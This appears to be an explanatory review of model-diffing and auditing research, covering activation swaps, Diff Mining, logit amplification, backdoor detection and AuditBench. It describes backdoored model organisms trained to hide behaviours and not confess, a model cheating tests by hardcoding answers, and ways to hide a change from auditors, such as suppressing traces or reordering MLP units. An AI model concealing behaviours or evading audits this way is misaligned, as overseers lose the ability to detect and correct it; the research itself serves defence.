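The outcome measure was the loss with the swap minus the loss without it, so a positive value means the swap made predictions worse. The table shows the average direction of the effect for three models, each fine-tuned on three sets of false facts.

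| Model | Fine-tuning documents | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Worse predictions | Better predictions |
| Llama 3.2 | Worse predictions | Better predictions |
| Gemma 3 1B | Worse predictions | Slightly worse, similar to the baseline |

The opposite effects in Qwen and Llama are strong evidence for overfitting. If the swap had merely damaged the models, their predictions should have worsened on both kinds of text. When the researchers repeated the test on models trained with unrelated text mixed in, removing the bias did less harm to predictions on the fine-tuning documents.

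### Why random vectors are a poor baseline

The researchers still had to rule out that swapping any direction would have a similar effect. Random vectors are a weak baseline here, as they are for steering, because later layers may make little use of them. Swapping along a random direction would also barely change the activation. In a space with 2,000 dimensions, it would typically move the activation by only about $1/\sqrt{2000}$, or 2%, of the distance between the two activations.

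They instead ran the reference model on chat text, picked two tokens at random and subtracted one token's activation from the other's. The model produced both activations, so their difference probably lies in directions that its later layers use. The average effect of 64 such vectors was close to zero in Qwen and Llama.

This is a better baseline, but it doesn't control for the size of the swap. The two models may differ much less along these vectors than along $\bar\delta$, so the baseline swap may change the activation less. A stricter control would move the activation the same distance along these vectors as along $\bar\delta$.

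The baseline was most useful in Gemma 3 1B, where swapping along the baseline vectors also made predictions worse. The researchers think fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far from the reference model's that replacing them along any direction caused damage. On unrelated text, swapping $\bar\delta$ had about as large an effect as the baseline, so they couldn't separate the effect of removing the bias from general disruption. On the fine-tuning documents, the effect was still much larger than the baseline, which is good evidence that Gemma uses the bias to predict those documents, but the test can't show whether the bias hurts its predictions on other text.

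### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* uses a form of model diffing that rebuilds a reasoning model's behaviour from its base model.

The researchers first trained a very small SAE on the average activations of sentences from a reasoning model's chains of thought. It sorted the sentences into categories, such as checking a result or going back to revise an approach. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write sentences of that kind. They also trained a general "bias" vector on random samples of the reasoning model's text.

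In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. The reasoning model's activations determine which category should come next, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The table gives the 2025 results on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The first four reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and QwQ-32B by reinforcement learning.

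| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

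The 91% is the best of five results, and the hybrid reached it by steering only 12% of tokens. The same base model scored 59.4% in one comparison and 63.4% in the other, so differences of a few points between rows may not be meaningful. On the easier GSM8K problems, the best recovery was 82% of a gap of only 2.2 percentage points.

Control experiments with QwQ-32B show what contributed to the 91%.

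| Version | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector and the right vectors at random times | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

The bias vector alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the improvement. The category vectors add another 7.6 points, but only when the hybrid uses them at the right times. That supports the paper's conclusion that training teaches a model when to use certain kinds of reasoning, but a general shift towards the reasoning model's style seems to matter more.

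Besides choosing when to steer, the reasoning model also influences which token is kept. The hybrid tries several steering strengths at each step and keeps the token that the reasoning model considers most likely, so some of the improvement could come from this selection. The control with random vectors scored only 0.4 points above the bias vector alone. If that control used the same selection step, token selection is less likely to be a large factor.

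These results are good evidence that the larger Qwen base models can already produce much of the reasoning when something prompts them at the right moment. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are much less informative because recovery was too low to tell whether the remaining gap came from new abilities or poorly chosen vectors.

### What swaps in each direction establish

If inserting the changed model's activation into the reference model produces the behaviour, that activation is sufficient for it. If inserting the reference model's activation into the changed model removes the behaviour, the changed model's own activation was necessary. Both conclusions are conditional on the rest of the receiving model. As with patching between prompts, either test can succeed without the other.

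In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) ran both on 12 behaviours in three models. As a transformer reads a prompt, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token in the KV cache, and later tokens use attention to read them. Copying the cache from one model to another in effect lets one model read the prompt and the other write the answer. The table shows how the behaviours mostly divided.

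| | Fine-tuned model loses the behaviour with the base model's cache | Fine-tuned model keeps the behaviour with the base model's cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model gains the behaviour with the fine-tuned cache** | The behaviour is in the cache: answering in German, refusing harmless requests, misalignment, sycophancy | The cache and the weights are each enough: step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
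| **Base model doesn't gain the behaviour** | The model needs both: misalignment in Qwen, when the swap leaves out the last prompt token | The behaviour is in the weights that write the answer: extracting data, parsing sentences, converting spelling to pronunciation |

A researcher who tested only the first direction on step-by-step reasoning in Llama would find that the cache is enough, and might wrongly conclude that the fine-tuned model depends on it. The results also depend on which positions are swapped, and for misalignment and sycophancy, adding the last prompt token made a substantial difference. That token belongs to the chat template and, like the other influential positions, was the same in every training example. This fits the template result in Gemma.

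The sorting also depends on how the models were trained. Most of the experiments used LoRA with a single learning rate. When the rate was higher, or when all the weights were trained, behaviours such as answering in German moved towards the cell where either the cache or the weights alone are enough to produce the behaviour.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a similar asymmetry using model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The scores below are for Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, before and after supervised fine-tuning. Zero means the answers don't separate the two kinds of text, and a negative score means the answers tend to be reversed.

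| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | Chat messages | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −0.23 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.73 | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | −0.27 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.31 | −0.50 |

On chat messages, eight base layers were enough to undo the effect of fine-tuning, but producing the effect took 16 fine-tuned layers, which gave a score of −0.70.

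### How mismatched activations can fake an effect

The textbook summaries in the same table show a different problem, which is that mixing layers from two models can itself change the score. With eight fine-tuned layers below 24 base layers, Apertus scored −0.50, far below either original model. With only one fine-tuned layer, it scored 0.73, well above both. The mixing must have contributed to these scores, since both fall outside the range between the two original models.

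The stitched models still wrote fluent text, so fluency doesn't rule out this kind of mismatch. A more specific sign was the combined probability of the two permitted answers, which was only 0.39 in the model with eight fine-tuned layers, compared with 0.68 in the base model and 0.83 in the fine-tuned one.

To check whether stitching disturbs every judgement, Laubrock asked the same models whether statements were true, a task on which fine-tuning had little effect. The Apertus mixtures stayed within 0.02 of the range between the two originals. However, both originals were good at this task, and a small disturbance is less likely to matter when a model's answers are far from chance. Laubrock points out that the right control would have been a task on which both models were near chance and fine-tuning had changed nothing.

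Tests that remove a behaviour are especially easy to misread, because anything that breaks the model will also remove the behaviour. When Loos and Eberle gave the fine-tuned parsing models the base model's cache for the whole text, including the answer, 17% to 41% of the answers turned into repetitive loops. Counting these as evidence that the models rely on their cache would exaggerate the effect. Tests that add a behaviour are less prone to this error, since a broken model is unlikely to start answering in good German.

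Researchers can catch coding mistakes by patching a model with its own activations, which should change nothing. They can also swap in a whole layer's activations at every position. If the later layers are the same in both models, the patched model should then make the same predictions as the model that supplied the activations. To measure mismatch between models, researchers can swap activations between two control models fine-tuned with different random seeds. If this changes behaviour as much as the original swap, the original result is weak evidence of a cause.

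## Testing the methods on models with a known change

Swapping activations can show whether a difference matters, but someone has to find the difference first. To test whether a method can find one, researchers apply the method to model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given an unusual behaviour, and compare the result with what they planted.

### How to score a result

Researchers have used several scores, and each can look good when the method isn't very useful.

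| Score | What counts as success | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token relevance | A judge model marks many of the listed tokens as related to the training | Whether anyone could work out the behaviour from them |
| Rank of a target word | A word that names the behaviour is near the top of the list | Behaviours that no single word describes |
| Agent's grade | An agent with the results describes the training accurately | Whether a failure comes from the method or the agent |
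| At least one hit | One of several guesses or latents matches the behaviour | How many false leads came with it |

A relevance judge is told what the training was about, which makes its task much easier than an auditor's. It may also ignore real traces of the training. The judge in *Diff Mining* is instructed to mark punctuation and other generic tokens as irrelevant. For a word-guessing organism whose secret word is "smile", the highest-ranked tokens include "selfies" and "photographers", but many of the others are dashes joined to common words, such as "—you". These dash tokens probably reflect the style of the training data, but the judge would reject them.

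An agent's grade also depends on its instructions. *Diff Mining* tells its agent to trust the token list over the agent's own conversations with the models when the two conflict, which raises the grade if the list is good but lowers it if the list is misleading.

Scores that require only one correct guess, such as the one in *Delta-Crosscoder*, don't penalise wrong ones. If an agent makes ten guesses, each with an independent 5% chance of being right, at least one will be right about 40% of the time. Such a score can still rank methods that make the same number of guesses, but it is a poor guide to how far to trust any one guess.

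### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining*, from August 2026, introduces a method of the same name that needs only the two models' logits. If $A$ is the reference model, $B$ is the changed model and $x$ is the text so far, the logit difference for token $v$ is

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell^B_v(x) - \ell^A_v(x)$$

The method then has three steps:

1. Run both models on 1,000 ordinary web texts and compute $\Delta_v$ for every token in the vocabulary at each of the first 30 positions.
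2. At each position, keep the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
3. Count how often each token appears in these 30,000 lists, and rank the tokens by that count.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an average token appears in 20 of the lists. In the organism trained on false baking advice, "Technique" appeared in 20% of the lists, or about 6,000. Irrelevant tokens can also appear far more often than average, because fine-tuning tends to raise some of the same logits in every context.

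The method can detect changes that are unlikely to show up in the models' answers. In one cake-baking organism, the logit for "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94. A rise of that size makes a token about 19 times more likely relative to tokens whose logits stay the same. If "cake" started with a probability of one in ten million, it would still be too rare to appear in a reasonable number of samples.

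Counting also limits the influence of any single context, because a token can gain at most one point from each. When the researchers ranked tokens by their mean or median logit difference instead, the results were noisy or showed nothing. The count worked well with lists of 100 tokens or more, at least ten positions and a few hundred texts.

The two models must share a tokenizer. Log probabilities work as well as logits, because converting between them shifts every token's difference by the same amount, so the tokens' ranking doesn't change. A service that returns only the five most likely tokens is harder to use, since the two models' lists may have few tokens in common. But five tokens can be enough for a narrower question. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) uses them to identify which of a fixed set of tasks someone has poisoned in the fine-tuning data.

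### Separating several topics

A single ranked list mixes everything the model learned. To separate the subjects, the researchers put the logit differences in a table $M$, with one row per context and one column per token. They keep the largest increases in each row and set everything else to zero. They then look for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

$$M \approx WH$$

In this non-negative matrix factorisation, each row of $H$ is a topic, a set of tokens whose logits tend to rise together, and each row of $W$ gives the strength of the topics in one context. Because no entry is negative, topics can only add to each other, which makes them easier to interpret than topics that can cancel.

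The researchers tried this with five topics on a model trained on two sets of false facts, one about cakes and one about comments in computer code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another had words such as "Script" and "Code". The third was almost entirely in capitals, like the headings in the training documents, and the last two grouped word endings and words with similar spacing and capitalisation. The method separated the two subjects, though not cleanly, since "Cake" appeared among the top ten tokens of at least four topics. An auditor would also have had to recognise that the last three topics reflected form rather than subject.

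### How well Diff Mining works

The main test used Qwen3 1.7B models trained on the baking documents with different amounts of ordinary web text mixed in. Mixing weakens the traces that the Activation Difference Lens relies on. At every ratio, from no web text to twice as much web text as baking documents, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and agents that saw its tokens got better grades.

This is a clear advantage, but it was shown on only one family of organisms. The comparison also used only the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, without Patchscope or steered answers, so it doesn't show how Diff Mining compares with the full method.

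A harder test used an open copy of a model from an auditing game for human teams. The developers had taught the model 52 false claims about which answers reward models score highly, then trained it to hide the claims. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training.) Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these claims.

| Token | Related claim about reward models |
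|---|---|
| "Kotlin" | They penalise a particular feature in Kotlin code |
| "chocolate" | They prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong |
| "atomic", "aluminum" | They prefer answers that give the atomic number of any element mentioned |
| "math" | They prefer answers that reassure the user that maths can be difficult |

The results depended on the text the models read. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which match a claim about answers in Spanish. School mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matches a claim about how to write probabilities.

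Finding a related token is much easier than finding the claim. "Kotlin" suggests that the training involved the programming language, but doesn't show what the model was taught about it, and few people would investigate "math" without a reason. The researchers also had the list of claims when they matched tokens to it. The result is best understood as a set of topics to ask the model about. The most common token, "AI", appeared in 61% of contexts and points to the theme that all 52 claims share.

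There is some evidence that the method also works on ordinary fine-tuning. On a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These words are common in that kind of reasoning, so the change was relatively easy to find.

### Amplifying rare behaviour before release

Logit-difference amplification uses the same subtraction to generate text. At each step, the researcher samples from

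$$\ell^{\text{amp}} = \ell^B + \alpha\,(\ell^B - \ell^A)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose that a harmful token competes with one harmless token, and that its logit is 7 below the harmless token's in the reference model and 5 below in the changed model. Its probability has risen from 0.09% to 0.7%, so a tester would need about 150 samples to see it once. With $\alpha = 2$, its logit is only 1 below and its probability is 27%.

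This lets researchers find rare behaviours with much less compute, but it also amplifies every other change. If a token initially ranks low enough, the amplification needed to bring it out may make the text incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never samples from the amplified model. However, amplification shows whole answers, which are easier to interpret than Diff Mining's list of words.

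Developers have begun to describe methods like these in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that they publish with new models. *Diff Mining* cites a section on logit-difference amplification in the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations in plain language, and attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at an output. Researchers can use either method on a single model, so these aren't necessarily comparisons. Experimenting with a method before release is also weaker evidence of its value than relying on it to decide whether to release the model.

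### Comparing only the answers

Outsiders can often see only the text that two models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, from February 2026, compares two ways to find differences in such text. In the first, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, software groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. The second, described earlier, uses an SAE on a separate reader model.

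Both pipelines started with answers to 1,000 real user prompts and produced hypotheses such as "the changed model uses more tables". A judge model then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each pair of answers, its verdict $J$ was 1 if the behaviour was stronger in the model that the hypothesis named, −1 if it was stronger in the other model, and 0 if the hypothesis didn't apply. The paper defines

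$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\#\{J \neq 0\}}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\{J = 1\}}{\#\{J \neq 0\}}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts. Frequency measures how often the difference appears, and accuracy how often the hypothesis names the right model when it does.

For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice applied to 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%) and predicted the right model all 17 times (an accuracy of 100%). Random guessing would get all 17 right about once in 131,000 tries.

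Reporting frequency and accuracy separately matters because very different findings can have the same combined score. An earlier measure is the share of prompts where the hypothesis identifies the right model minus the share where it identifies the wrong one, which equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). The harmful-advice hypothesis scores 3.4%, the same as a hypothesis that applies to every prompt but identifies the right model only 51.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

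| Models | Known or measured difference | Language-model pipeline | SAE pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training on risky advice | Harmful advice | Found | Found, partly as "simplified or overly confident" advice |
| Same pair | Average answer falls from 496 to 68 tokens | Found | Missed |
| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume that the user is female | The hidden assumption | Missed | Missed |
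| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, stable and preview versions | Answers with tables rise from 0.7% to 13.9% | Found, as more tables | Found, as more "\|" and "-" characters |

The two pipelines had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but the language model's descriptions were more general and usually more useful. The SAE pipeline missed a sevenfold drop in length, which is a serious failure. Its latents represent what is in the text, and perhaps none of them represented length.

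Accuracy and frequency do not measure what a method misses. In the Gemma case, both pipelines reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers, so their hypotheses could score well even though both missed the planted behaviour. The changed model never stated its assumption in its answers. The paper suggests that access to the model's internals might have revealed it, which is plausible, though the paper did not test this. More prompts that invite assumptions about the user might also have revealed the planted one.

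The Gemini comparison is the most practical of the three because neither version was a model organism and the differences were undocumented. The researchers confirmed the increase in tables by searching the answers for table formatting.

### Backdoors that leave no trace

Comparing logits works well if fine-tuning leaves a trace on ordinary text, but someone who wants to hide a change can train that trace away. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. They compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs, and scored them all by the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour.

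Their weight-based method takes each matrix that writes to the residual stream and subtracts the reference model's version from the changed model's. It then splits the result into

$$W^B - W^A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction that the changed matrix now writes more strongly, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly. The researchers keep the four directions with the largest $\sigma_i$. They use a Jacobian lens to estimate how a small push along each direction would change the final layer and convert the result into a ranking of words.

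The table shows ranks out of 72,558 words, with 1 the best. In the suppressed versions, training also penalised the model for giving the target words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger.

| Method | "hate" | "hate", suppressed | Whale words | Whale words, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation Difference Lens, logit lens only | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
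| Diff Mining | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

On the ordinary backdoors, Diff Mining did about as well as reading the weights. Once training had suppressed the trace, only the weight comparison still worked. (The Activation Difference Lens is better than these ranks suggest. They combine many layers, and in its best layer it put the target first for both ordinary backdoors. But an auditor wouldn't know which layer to read.)

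The suppression test is harsh because training penalised the same words that determine the score. Related words that training didn't penalise, such as "dolphin", might still have revealed the subject.

The weight comparison also has weaknesses. Someone can reorder an MLP's hidden units without changing what the model computes, as in the toy network from the first section. This makes the weight difference large in every direction, which hides the backdoor. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream also hides it, because the comparison leaves those matrices out. Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens still work in both cases. No method withstood every attempt to hide the change, so using a weight comparison and an output comparison together is safer than using either alone.

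Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. For one of its LoRA versions, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked high and seemed to reveal the backdoor, but they ranked just as high for the control. The method had detected that both models' training involved refusals, not that a trigger switched refusals off in one of them. Most earlier tests compared organisms only with their base models, so they couldn't have caught this mistake.

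### Do internal tools help an auditor?

In the largest test of auditing tools in 2026, tools that use only a model's outputs did better. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

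| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied inputs from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied inputs | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the agent has started, with varied inputs | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools all used a second model to write many different inputs. Without the second model, the same three techniques were no better than chatting with the model being tested. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on the hardest.

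Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent can have good evidence and still fail. When investigating a model that cheats on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers, the agent saw SAE latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, but it asked generic coding questions and never guessed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty was harmful, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

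The internal tools in this benchmark read or steered one model at a time and never compared it with its reference, so the results provide little evidence about model diffing. The original Llama model is public, so researchers could test model diffing more directly by running Diff Mining or a weight comparison on the 56 models.

An internal tool can appear to help when asking the model better questions would have revealed the same thing. *Pando* (2026) controls for this with organisms that explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and gives the output-only baseline the same questions and answers as the internal methods. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model did at least as well as every internal method. Internal access is therefore most valuable when a model can't or won't describe what it is doing, although most internal methods failed even then.

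Diff Mining is a good first step for someone with access to both models' logits, because it takes little compute and did as well as any other method on ordinary backdoors. Examining the models' internals is worth the extra work if someone may have hidden the change, or if the behaviour might not show in the outputs.

### Are the test models too easy?

The Activation Difference Lens results led to the objection that narrowly trained organisms are too easy a test. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may apply to their own models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps an agent find planted behaviours would also help it find behaviours that arose naturally.

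Success depends on how researchers train the organism, which is also the main finding of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51% for models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the simpler training not to confess to it. The rate was 22% for models trained on example conversations and given the stronger version of that training.

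However, narrow training can also make a model organism unrealistically hard to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 19 models with harmless planted quirks and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They also retrained 80 organisms from *Pando*. Some of the original versions had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", even when asked for reasons. The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose general abilities recovered most. These are correlations, so lost abilities may not have caused the lens to fail, but it is still worth checking an organism's ordinary abilities before blaming a method.

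The same researchers advise against routinely mixing in chat data, because some organisms trained that way wrote worse answers and less natural reasoning. This seems to conflict with the earlier advice to mix in unrelated data, but the experiments behind that advice mostly used web text. They suggest moving the finished organism part of the way back towards its reference model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W^A + q\,W^B$$

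A smaller $q$ preserves more of the original abilities and weakens the planted behaviour, but it wouldn't make the organism harder to analyse with the weight comparison described above. The new weight difference, $q(W^B - W^A)$, has the same directions $u_i$ as before, so the method would return the same words.

Training affects some methods more than others, so the ranking of methods on easy organisms may not hold on hard ones. In AuditBench, several tools that helped the agent on the easiest models made it perform worse on the hardest. Researchers therefore need to test a new method on organisms from several kinds of training and report a separate result for each.
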